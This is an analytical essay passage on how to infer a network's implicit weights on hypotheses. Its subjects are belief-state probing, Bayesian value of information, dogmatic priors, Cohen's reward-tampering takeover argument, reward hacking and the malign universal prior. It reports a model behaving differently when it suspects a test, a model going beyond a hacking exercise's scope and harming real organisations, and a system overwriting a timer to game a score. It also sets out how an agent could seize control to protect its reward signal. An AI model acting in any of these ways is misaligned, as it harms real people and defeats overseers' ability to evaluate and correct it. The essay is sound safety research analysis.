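If a network's forecasts behave like a mixture, the network might also represent the weights internally. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such representations in small transformers. They trained the transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols has a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far.

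One of their examples is a process that repeats a zero, a one and a random digit. Suppose an observer doesn't know where in the cycle the process starts. After seeing "01", the observer knows that a random digit comes next. After "10", two positions in the cycle are equally probable. The next digit has an even chance of being a one in both cases, but the forecasts for the digit after that differ. After "01" it must be a zero, while after "10" it has a 3/4 chance of being a one. A network that treated "01" and "10" as the same would make worse forecasts one step later.

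In the main experiments, which used more complicated processes, Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing an input) and used linear regression to estimate the ideal belief state from them. In a process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal, and the regression recovered it from the activations. The regression still recovered the fractal when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states so that the states no longer matched the inputs.

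Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, and the transformer represented them differently even though many give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-digit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The representation was spread over several layers, so the regression worked only when it used all of them.

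This is good evidence that small transformers carry information equivalent to implicit weights. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use this information to perform Bayesian updates. Their processes had only three to five hidden states, and a language model could not store an exact belief state for something as complicated as ordinary text. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so a network might still contain a set of weights that a linear regression fails to find.

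### When the hypotheses make the same forecasts

These methods all depend on differences between the hypotheses' predictions. If both hypotheses about the lamp give a flash a probability of 0.9, the mixture is 0.9w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 for any w, so the forecast gives no information about w.

If two hypotheses make the same predictions over the training data, shifting weight between them doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent gets no signal about how to weight them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. They expect a transformer to represent the states of a minimal model, because good prediction requires it to distinguish only pasts that lead to different futures. It doesn't need to represent which of the equivalent models is true.

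A network may therefore have no weights for some pairs of hypotheses. To attribute weights to it, we need to find something that would differ if the weights were different. This could be its behaviour in situations where the hypotheses make different predictions, the contents of its activations, or its choices.

### New situations and the inductive-bias probe

If two hypotheses agree only over a limited range, we can test the network outside that range. For example, suppose the walker's untried door would open with probability 0.01 if it was locked and 0.99 if it was not when someone turned the handle. A network that forecast a 0.108 chance of the door opening would be giving "locked" an implicit weight of 0.9.

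This calculation assumes that the network still mixes the same two hypotheses when the handle turns. Training on mornings when nobody touched the handle does not guarantee this. The network's answer could come from an unrelated feature of the network, just as networks trained on a short stretch of the curve x² continue in a straight line outside it.

Researchers can also look for differences by teaching the network something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) proposes an "inductive bias probe" for foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The researcher chooses a possible world model, generates many small artificial datasets consistent with it, fits the foundation model to each one, and examines how the fitted model extrapolates. If the network has learned the world model, it should tend to learn functions that depend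 on the states in that model, such as a planet's position and velocity.

Vafa's team ran one of its tests on planetary orbits. Kepler's laws describe a planet's path as an ellipse without using forces, while Newton's mechanics derives the path from gravity and so also gives the force on the planet. For a single small planet circling a heavy star, the two give the same path, so success at predicting paths does not show which account a network has learned. The team found that a network could predict orbits well and still fail to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks.

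The result is evidence against inferring a world model from good forecasts. It doesn't quantify the network's weight on Newtonian mechanics, and it depends on the researcher's choice of world model. The probe also changes the network, so its results reflect how the researcher fits the new data as well as what the network had already learned. For example, a network might contain useful information about gravity that brief fine-tuning fails to bring out.

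### Reading weights from choices

A planner's choices depend on both its hypothesis weights and the value it assigns to each possible outcome, so the choices alone may not reveal the weights.

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a cellar near a river. Ana gives a flood a probability of 0.2 and would lose £100 if it happened. Ben gives it a probability of 0.4 and would lose £50. Both have an expected loss of £20, so each would pay up to £20 for a barrier that prevented all the damage. If we can observe only what they are willing to pay, we can't tell which of them gives the flood more weight. In general, doubling the weight of the dangerous hypothesis and halving the stakes leaves this kind of choice unchanged.

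New evidence can separate the two. Suppose a flood warning is four times as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't. After a warning, Ana's probability should rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so she would pay up to £50. Ben's should rise from 0.4 to about 0.73, so he would pay only about £36. Someone who knew the likelihood ratio and saw a person's price before and after the warning could work out that person's original probability.

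This method works for Ana and Ben because we assumed that they update by Bayes' rule, agree about what the warning means, and don't change how much they value the things in their cellars. We can't assume any of this about a neural network. The method also fails when two hypotheses make the same predictions about every possible observation.

A bet with a fixed prize does not solve the problem either. Leonard Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices among bets, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same to them whichever hypothesis is true. If Ana would value £10 more after a flood than without one, the price she would pay for a bet on the flood would depend on both her probability of a flood and how much the money would be worth to her.

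### "This is a test" and "this is real use"

A current example of these difficulties is how AI systems infer whether they are being tested. Developers test a model before release by giving it realistic tasks. If a test is realistic enough, the hypotheses "this is a test" and "this is real use" give almost the same probability to everything in the prompt. They differ about what happens afterwards, such as whether an email will reach a real person. A model that treats the two cases differently could behave well in tests and badly in real use, so developers want to know how much weight it gives to each hypothesis.

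The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

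This figure measures how often the model considered a hypothesis, not how probable it judged the hypothesis to be. A model that wrote "this could be a test, but probably isn't" in 96 runs out of 100 would get the same score as one that wrote "this is certainly a test" just as often. The stakes can also affect how often a possibility comes up. A doctor may consider a heart attack with nearly every patient who has chest pain, while thinking it only 2% likely, because missing one would be so serious.

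The figure also does not show whether the model can tell tests from real use. We would need to know how often it considers the possibility of a test when people are really using it. If that rate were also 96%, these remarks would not distinguish the two situations. A model that never mentions tests might still have a high implicit weight on "this is a test", because it might not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

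Anthropic has tried to look inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, the evidence that the model is treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Anthropic models.

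These scores are more relevant than a count of remarks because they concern the model's choices, but a score of 8 does not mean a probability of 0.8. cheema objects that Anthropic's published results give little idea of how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. Measuring this would require changing the awareness while keeping the task the same, then comparing the model's behaviour. Even a large change would not reveal the weight, since a model might think a test only slightly more probable than before but care much less about the consequences of its actions in a test.

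An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a weight from a model's reasoning. UK AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

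Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers also described similar situations to the model and asked it directly about them. It frequently attacked even in situations where it had answered that an attack would harm real people.

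One possible explanation is that the model's implicit weight on "these people are real" is lower during the exercise than when someone asks about it. Another is that the weight is high in both cases, but harm to real people counts for little in the model's choices. A model that gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.1 and rates the harm at 100 assigns an expected harm of 10, as does one that gives it a weight of 0.9 and rates the harm at about 11. A third explanation is that the stated reasoning has little influence on the action, in which case it is poor evidence of either the weight or how the model rates the harm.

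The direct questions make it harder to attribute the attacks to an honest mistake about whether the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning contains the claim that the situation is simulated. A misaligned model does not reliably follow the goals its developers intended.

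## How the weights change what a planner does

The two accounts of the barometer predict rain equally well but lead a planner to act differently. The same can happen when hypotheses differ about where a planner's rewards come from. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts and learns to act in ways that bring higher rewards. The distal hypothesis is that reward tracks the state of the world that the agent's designers care about, while the proximal hypothesis is that it tracks the signal that reports this state. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the signal is accurate.

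Suppose an agent can either do its ordinary work or interfere with the signal, with these rewards:

| Action | Reward if the distal hypothesis is true | Reward if the proximal hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 10 |
| Interference | 0 | 100 |

If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a weight of p, interference has an expected reward of 100p, so it beats ordinary work when p is above 0.1. Two agents with weights of 0.09 and 0.11 would make the same forecasts for every ordinary working day, but the first would keep working and the second would interfere.

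### The value of a test

At a weight of 0.05 on the proximal hypothesis, interfering has an expected reward of 5 and working has a reward of 10, so the agent keeps working. Suppose it could first run a test that settled which hypothesis is true. With probability 0.05, the test would confirm the proximal hypothesis, and the agent would interfere and receive 100. Otherwise it would work and receive 10. Its expected reward with the test is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, which is 4.5 more than without it, so the agent benefits from the test if running it reduces its reward by less than 4.5.

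Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. It equals 90p when p is below 0.1. Above 0.1 it equals 10(1 − p), because the agent would interfere anyway and the test could only stop it from interfering by mistake. The value peaks at 9 when p is 0.1.

The agent can also test interference by trying it once, which shows it which action to repeat. At a weight of 0.05, this attempt loses 5 on average, but the agent can expect to make up the loss if it has at least two more choices to make.

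A much smaller weight can justify the test when the agent has a long future. If the agent will face the same choice N times after the test, the test is worth 90pN. A test that forfeits 10, the reward for one round of ordinary work, is worthwhile when p is above 1/(9N). With a million choices ahead, that threshold is about one in nine million. Under the universal prior, the proximal hypothesis would exceed it even if its shortest program were 23 bits longer than the distal hypothesis's.

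### Rewards that no observation reveals

A test has no value if both hypotheses predict the same result for it. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An agent has two actions, each of which puts the world into a different state, but it receives the same observation whatever it does. Under one hypothesis, the state reached by the first action earns a reward of 1 and the other state earns 0. Under the other hypothesis, the rewards are reversed. The agent never sees the reward. The best policy is always to take the first action if the first hypothesis is true, and always to take the second action if the other is true.

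The agent's behaviour in this example depends entirely on its prior. If it gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.51, it should take the first action every time. If the second hypothesis is true, it will then earn nothing forever and never find out. Caution would not help because nothing is irreversible, and better knowledge of the world's mechanics would not help because the agent already knows exactly how its actions change the state.

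Kosoy compares this to valuing the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to anything else. A woman in Dominica who pays to protect someone in Africa from malaria is in a different position, because somebody could check the result even though she may never see it. Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards only to states that differ in what the agent could observe after some course of action. She proves that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

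The experiment may still interfere with the task. In another of her examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the shape. The agent therefore has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from a few looks.

The remedy also excludes some goals that designers might want. A bodyguard robot destroyed while blocking a bullet would never observe whether the person survived. If every outcome after its destruction looks the same to the robot, this kind of reward function must value them all equally. Kosoy considers workarounds, such as allowing unobservable rewards after the agent's death, but this gives up the guarantee that the agent can learn what to do.

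### A prior that prevents its own correction

An agent can also have a useful test available and never run it because, given its own beliefs, skipping the test is always the better choice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no program can run exactly. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to an agent that acts. It gives a positive weight to every environment in a class that includes all the computable ones, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

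Let π be any policy that a program can calculate, such as always pressing the left-hand button. Let ξ be any universal mixture, meaning a weighted average that gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small positive number. By the theorem, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which continuing to follow π is the only optimal action whenever the agent has followed π so far and the average future reward that ξ predicts for continuing is above ε.

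The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new mixture is:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment with positive weight in ξ also has positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is universal too. As long as the agent follows π, every observation has the same probability under ν and ξ, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε.

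If ε is 0.01, ν has a weight of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and ξ has a weight of about 0.0099. Departing from π would yield 0 if ν is correct and at most 1 on average if ξ is, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. If following π has an expected value of 0.3, the agent will follow it, no matter how much better the alternatives really are. The agent could distinguish ν from ξ only by departing from π, which it never does. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

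The agent's forecasts can still be excellent. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. But an agent that earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly could stick with a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent choosing among slot machines could stay with any machine that pays something.

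A rule that allows only universal machines with short emulators may not rule out the dogmatic prior. At ε = 0.01, a machine that produces this prior needs only 7 extra bits to emulate the original machine. To emulate the dogmatic machine, the original needs a description of the policy π, but a policy such as "always press the left-hand button" has a short description. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, which leaves the earlier problem of defining a natural one.

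Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ. For each environment, the prior gives much more weight to a copy than to the original. The copy behaves the same way as long as the agent follows π but punishes any departure from it.

The theorem shows that such priors exist, but not that an ordinary prior is one of them. The threat of endless punishment also has little effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which every situation remains reachable from every other. No mistake is permanent in these environments, so an agent whose effective planning horizon grows without bound does learn to act optimally.

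Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts on it for a while. An agent with the dogmatic prior would then sometimes act as if departures from π were safe, but those departures might really lead to hell. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an exploring agent that eventually performs well on average in every environment in the class, has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

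### The magic box

A dogmatic prior keeps an agent from running a test that would help it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne worry instead about a test that an agent would run but its designers would prefer it didn't. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), they argue that an advanced agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied its operators, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

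Cohen explained the main example in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays an accurate score, between 0 and 1, of how good the world is. Engineers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number in the camera's image. Both hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards, because the two numbers have always been the same.

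The agent could test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. An agent with a weight of 0.05 on the proximal hypothesis would assign a 95% chance to the reward still matching the box. But the engineers built the system to pass on whatever the camera sees, so the test will always refute the distal hypothesis, and an agent with any positive starting weight on the proximal one will end up believing it. The starting weight matters mainly because it determines whether the agent runs the test.

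Once the agent plans with the proximal hypothesis, holding up a piece of paper is not enough, because people might take the paper away or switch the agent off. Cohen argues that the best plan for long-term reward is to take over the world and use all available resources to protect the camera's input. Even a small improvement would be worth the effort, such as building defences against comets to reduce the chance of ever losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

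Cohen argues that nobody has a convincing way to turn an instruction like "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions as intended. Designers could instead give the agent a fixed formula that calculates reward from its observations. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied how agents might take shortcuts to reward that bypass their intended objectives. An agent might, for example, leave the formula alone but arrange for it to receive observations that produce high reward. Cohen argues that their solution to this requires designers to supply an accurate model of the environment, which nobody can do for the real world.

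In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022), an essay defending the paper, Cohen sets out its six assumptions. In simpler words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where reward comes from.
2. An advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
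3. It probably does not have a large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible, and cheap according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

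The first four lead to an agent that runs the experiment and adopts the proximal hypothesis, and the last two lead to that agent defeating the people who try to stop it. "Sufficiently advanced" means capable enough to take over the world, so the argument does not cover agents that are only as capable as people.

### Whether agents look for the source of their reward

Cohen supports Assumption 1 with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. To do better than a human therapist, the agent would have to form good hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it. But forming hypotheses about the patient is different from forming hypotheses about reward. A chess program could earn high rewards by trying to win at chess, without considering rewards at all.

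Cohen accepts this for chess but not for tasks in which the agent has to learn from its rewards as it goes. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what produces a high score, then use that in the rest. Objectors replied that people do this by starting with ideas about what counts as success in a game and revising them. Cohen answered that when reward measures success, looking for the source of success is the same as looking for the source of reward.

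In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner makes a more general objection. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing its task without getting reward. An agent trained to find pizza, for example, would be a reward optimiser if it preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner argues that common training methods do not automatically produce such agents. These methods use reward to adjust a network's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations came before the reward. The resulting agent may pursue pizza, or something else that accompanied reward during training, rather than reward itself.

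The interviewer on Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps only the puppies that do best at a trick, later generations may be good at it without any dog learning that it is part of a selection process. Cohen replied that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same thing, an agent with an enormous inductive bias towards the distal hypothesis.

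The two descriptions fit the same behaviour only while the signal is accurate. Suppose glare on the camera's lens makes it read a displayed 0.3 as 0.8, and the agent receives 0.8. An agent that seeks reward and gives the proximal hypothesis a small positive weight should now increase that weight, and may begin to interfere. An agent that wants the world to be good can learn exactly how the camera works and still have no reason to cover it, just as someone can understand why a drug would feel good and decline to take it. In the table of rewards, such an agent would give interference a value of 0 even if it were certain of the proximal hypothesis. Before the glare, an observer could not tell the two agents apart by their choices, for the same reason that an observer could not infer a buyer's probability of a flood from the price of a flood barrier.

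Both sides also use humans as evidence. People rarely try to maximise the dopamine in their brains, which suggests that a creature that learns from reward need not pursue it. Cohen answers that people are poor evidence about agents that learn only from reward, because people have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that did not come from reinforcement learning. His interviewer raised a similar point about evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but has produced people who mostly pursue other things. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and works only through lives actually lived. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined situations of this kind. This supports the claim that better training would produce better reward-seekers, but only where the training includes situations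 in which maximising reward differs from doing the task.

Much depends on whether the agent keeps learning after deployment. *Two notions of a goal* notes that an agent whose training stops before deployment only chooses actions after that, while an agent that learns continually does so while acting. Cohen's video-game player must see its score to improve. An agent that has finished training and receives no rewards in use has no such signal to learn from or interfere with. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings, which is a claim about what developers will want to build.

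### What reward hacking adds

Reports of reward hacking in AI systems since 2025 bear less directly on this dispute than the name suggests, because people use the term both for tampering with a reward signal and for finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Turner (TurnTrout) argued that a 2025 result from OpenAI showed a model trying to pass tests rather than to get reward.

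A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* offered a harder case for Turner. An AI system was told to minimise a function's running time, and it overwrote the timer to return zeros. This looks like the paper in front of the camera, since the system changed the measurement and not the function's speed. But this doesn't prove that the system wanted reward. The instruction mentioned only time, and a system that took "time" to mean the timer's reading could do the same thing without considering its reward.

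A model can also learn to game tasks without a faulty reward. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it game tasks, and some people have speculated that even well-specified rewards could do the same by teaching it to be persistent.

These cases show that current systems can find actions that separate a measurement from the thing it was meant to measure, which the camera experiment requires. They do not show how much weight a system gives to the proximal hypothesis, or whether it represents that hypothesis at all. In one respect, Cohen's argument has become stronger since 2022, because developers now usually apply reinforcement learning to language models that already have a concept of reward from their training text. If such a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward and succeeds, training can strengthen that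 reasoning.

### Whether the agent acts on the value of a test

Assumption 2 applies the arithmetic of the payoff example to an advanced agent. In Cohen's example, an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more probable than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not bother to test them. An agent should run the test if the hypotheses are comparably plausible, the test sacrifices little reward, and the agent will be acting for a long time.

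Some designs would break this assumption. Cohen describes a pessimistic agent that considers several plausible world models and judges each action by the worst result they predict. In the payoff example, the worst result is 0 for interference and 10 for ordinary work, so this agent chooses ordinary work even if it gives the proximal hypothesis a weight of 0.9. It would not run the test either, because in the worst case it would go on working after the test anyway. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it and learns from the result.

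Another such design is a quantiliser, an agent that imitates a person but keeps only the person's better performances, such as the top tenth by expected reward. With a perfect model of the person, a quantiliser would only do things the person might do. But Cohen notes that an imperfect model, unsure what the person would do, may give a one-in-a-million chance to actions no person would take. If the quantiliser keeps only the top trillionth, it can choose those actions, and it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

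Cohen thinks Assumption 2 can fail, but that it is hard to act very competently without deciding rationally what to learn about, and that developers who are not trying to avoid the assumption will mostly satisfy it. Some may avoid it by accident, since they already train agents to stay close to human behaviour for practical reasons. Cohen expects this training to become much less useful once agents are generally better than people.

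### How large an inductive bias would have to be

Assumption 3 allows the agent to have an inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis, as long as the bias is not so large that testing the hypothesis is a waste of effort.

Cohen's main example of a system that would violate the assumption is an agent that has only ever played chess. Under the distal hypothesis, the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. Under the proximal hypothesis, the world is a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game, and reward comes from the memory cell that records the result. The proximal hypothesis needs much more description, and an agent that can only move pieces would find it hard even to devise an experiment to test it. Cohen expects the agent to take the distal hypothesis for granted.

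If an agent's work in the wider world requires it to understand computers, cameras and buildings, its world model already contains the parts that the proximal hypothesis needs. The hypothesis then adds only the claim that reward comes from one of these parts.

Suppose that, under the universal prior, the proximal hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the distal one for the chess player, but only ten more for the agent in the wider world (both figures are invented). The second agent would give the proximal hypothesis a weight of about 1 in 1,025. With the rewards in the table, a test that reduced the agent's reward by 10 would be worthwhile if it had about 114 further choices to make. The chess player's weight would be about 1 in 10^301, and no realistic future would include enough choices to justify the test. Each extra bit doubles the number of future choices needed, so a bias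 that is large enough to deter an agent with a short future from testing may be too small to deter one that plans over centuries.

Cohen considers whether developers could keep advanced agents in small artificial worlds. AlphaTensor, for instance, searched a limited space of mathematical objects for faster ways to multiply matrices, and its results were useful outside that space. But people had to recognise that the problem was worth solving. Cohen argues that a very advanced agent could find such problems better than people can, so operators with real-world goals would have little reason to confine it to a small world. He also expects developers to build many agents on ready-made world models, which would make the proximal hypothesis simple to express.

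Cohen also argues that ruling out a reasonable hypothesis without evidence is a kind of dogmatism, and that an agent that did this to the proximal hypothesis would probably do it to many others and perform worse as a result. This is less convincing for hypotheses that are observationally equivalent. An agent that gave the proximal hypothesis no weight would lose no predictive accuracy until somebody interfered with the signal, so ordinary training would not penalise it. The harm Cohen describes would occur only if the bias spread to hypotheses that make different predictions about the agent's work. Whether a bias can be narrow enough to avoid this depends on the learner.

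Whether the assumption holds also depends on how the learner measures simplicity. Just as a contrived universal machine could make a shrinking disk simpler than an infinite plane, a network's design and training could make one account of reward much easier to learn than the other. Nobody has measured this difference for an advanced agent. Cohen's estimates deliberately lean towards optimism and assume that at least ten careless groups run very advanced agents. He gives a 25% chance that Assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of those groups' agents, but only a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

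Designers might try to increase the bias. The podcast's other interviewer asked whether engineers could teach the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking the result as wrong. Cohen imagined a button that they would press to signal that the current reading is not a real reward. The distal hypothesis would stay the same, but the proximal hypothesis would need an exception, such as "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button", which would make it slightly longer to describe. The training would not refute this longer version, because the agent receives no reward while the button is down, so the hypothesis could predict anything for those times.

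If the exception took five bits, it would divide the hypothesis's weight by about 32. Cohen suggested that further moves of this kind might increase the difference without limit, until the agent never considered the proximal hypothesis, and said he would like others to investigate this. But a short rule may summarise many separate exceptions. After ten different buttons, an agent might adopt the rule "reward is the number the camera sees, unless people mark it as invalid", which covers all ten and takes only slightly more bits than a single exception. A prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they use would reduce the proximal hypothesis's weight more directly.

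### Whether a cheap experiment exists

An experiment can lose little reward under one hypothesis and a great deal under another, so Assumption 4 requires the loss to be small under both. The dogmatic prior shows why this matters. An agent with this prior would learn a lot by departing from π, but under the hypothesis with nearly all the weight, a single departure would lose it every future reward.

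Engineers might try to deter an agent from running the camera experiment by protecting the equipment and punishing any attempt to interfere with it. Cohen replies that to show these measures are enough, the engineers would have to rule out every plan that would let a more inventive agent run the experiment without much difficulty or penalty. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not show that such a plan exists in any given case.

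The assumption is easier to break with a myopic agent, one that cares only about rewards in the near future. For an agent concerned only with the next hour, a ten-minute experiment uses up a sixth of the time that matters. Taking over the world in an hour also seems very hard. Cohen warns that a designer has to consider how the hour is measured. A slightly longer limit might not be safe if the agent could break the clock within an hour and a half and so postpone the end of the period. The assumption also fails for agents that stop learning, because an experiment cannot change their hypotheses. Cohen doubts that many developers will give up long-term planning or continual learning without a specific reason.

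### Whether the agent could take control

An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis would cause a catastrophe only if it could act on that belief on a large scale. Assumption 5 implies that it probably could, because it treats an achievement as probably possible when no conceivable argument rules it out. This rule of thumb is generous, since people often cannot prove that impossible things are impossible. The interviewer on Hear This Idea pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed.

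Cohen describes a design that might support an argument of the required kind. The agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room throughout each episode. The agent can affect the room only by displaying text, and its objective counts only rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. Detectors end the episode immediately if the seal is at risk. The agent could still flatter or deceive the operator to get reward, but a plan that depended on events outside the room would take effect too late to increase its reward. Cohen thinks this would work if the engineering were sound, but he expects few developers to make the effort unless they are trying to avoid this particular danger or a law requires it.

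If the agent can take control, Assumption 6 implies that it would. It would compete with people for resources, using all the energy it could get to protect its source of reward, while people need some of that energy to grow food. A much more capable player would win almost by definition, because "sufficiently advanced" means capable enough to take over. It is harder to say whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen thought it plausible, though not especially likely, that it would take another 80 years.

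People might also use other advanced agents to protect themselves. Cohen answers that agents that also learn from reward and satisfy the first four assumptions would interfere with their own reward signals if they could. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. When the interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting another, Cohen thought this would be unstable, because a small advantage could let either agent win decisively. His first reply is weaker against defenders that do not learn from reward. He would prefer developers to use only systems that imitate people, and a good enough imitation of a human guard would refuse the offer whenever the guard would.

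## The argument that a simplicity prior favours simulated worlds

Cohen's agent comes to believe the proximal hypothesis because its own experiment supports it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that a prior can mislead a learner without such evidence. He claimed that the universal prior, which weights programs by their length, gives much of its weight to programs in which agents in another universe produce the learner's data. These agents could mislead anyone who acted on the forecasts, so Christiano called the prior malign. The debate has mostly been on internet forums, where the index page *malign prior arguments* lists posts from 2018 to 2025. Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

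### The steps of the argument

Suppose somebody uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will show next from a long recording of its output, and bases an important decision on the forecast. (Nobody can do this, because the universal prior is not computable.) The forecast depends mostly on the shortest programs that reproduce the recording so far.

A full description of the camera's surroundings would be long. Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, and listing the state of each would take roughly 10^51 bits. A program that started from simple laws and simple early conditions, then calculated the whole history of the universe, could be far shorter. It would take far longer to run, but the universal prior does not penalise running time. The "direct program" is the shortest one that calculates our universe in this way and reads the data at the camera's location.

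Xu argues that a different program could be shorter still. The argument has five steps:

1. Short programs can calculate whole universes in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents will want to influence people in other universes who use the universal prior.
3. They can work out what data those people have, and reproduce the data at a place in their own universe from which a short program would read its output.
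4. A program that calculates their universe and reads that place (the "simulators' program") can be shorter than the direct program.
5. The user acts on the forecast, so the agents gain something by changing the data at an important moment.

In the fourth step, going through a second universe whose inhabitants simulate ours might make the program shorter, even though calculating that universe seems like extra work. Xu compares this to an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is to type that one command with its repeated letters and put an ordinary Python program in quotes.

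To illustrate the third step, Xu imagines a program that calculates our universe and, from the year 2100, each hour prints a one if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a zero if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. That program is too long to carry much weight, but agents who understood the laws of their universe could look for places that much shorter programs would read.

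The evidence for the first step comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu estimates that its rules take about 4 to 6 bytes in the programming language that suits them best. He allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", for a total of about 16. He suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe that produces intelligent agents, but he offers no proof that such a small starting pattern would develop into intelligent life.

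Xu compares this range with the amount of information in the user's data, which would reveal that somebody is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. He puts that amount at a million bytes or more, so even 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents seems small. But the odds between two programs depend on the difference between their lengths, not their ratio, and a difference of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) would make the longer program's weight negligible.

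### Counting the bits

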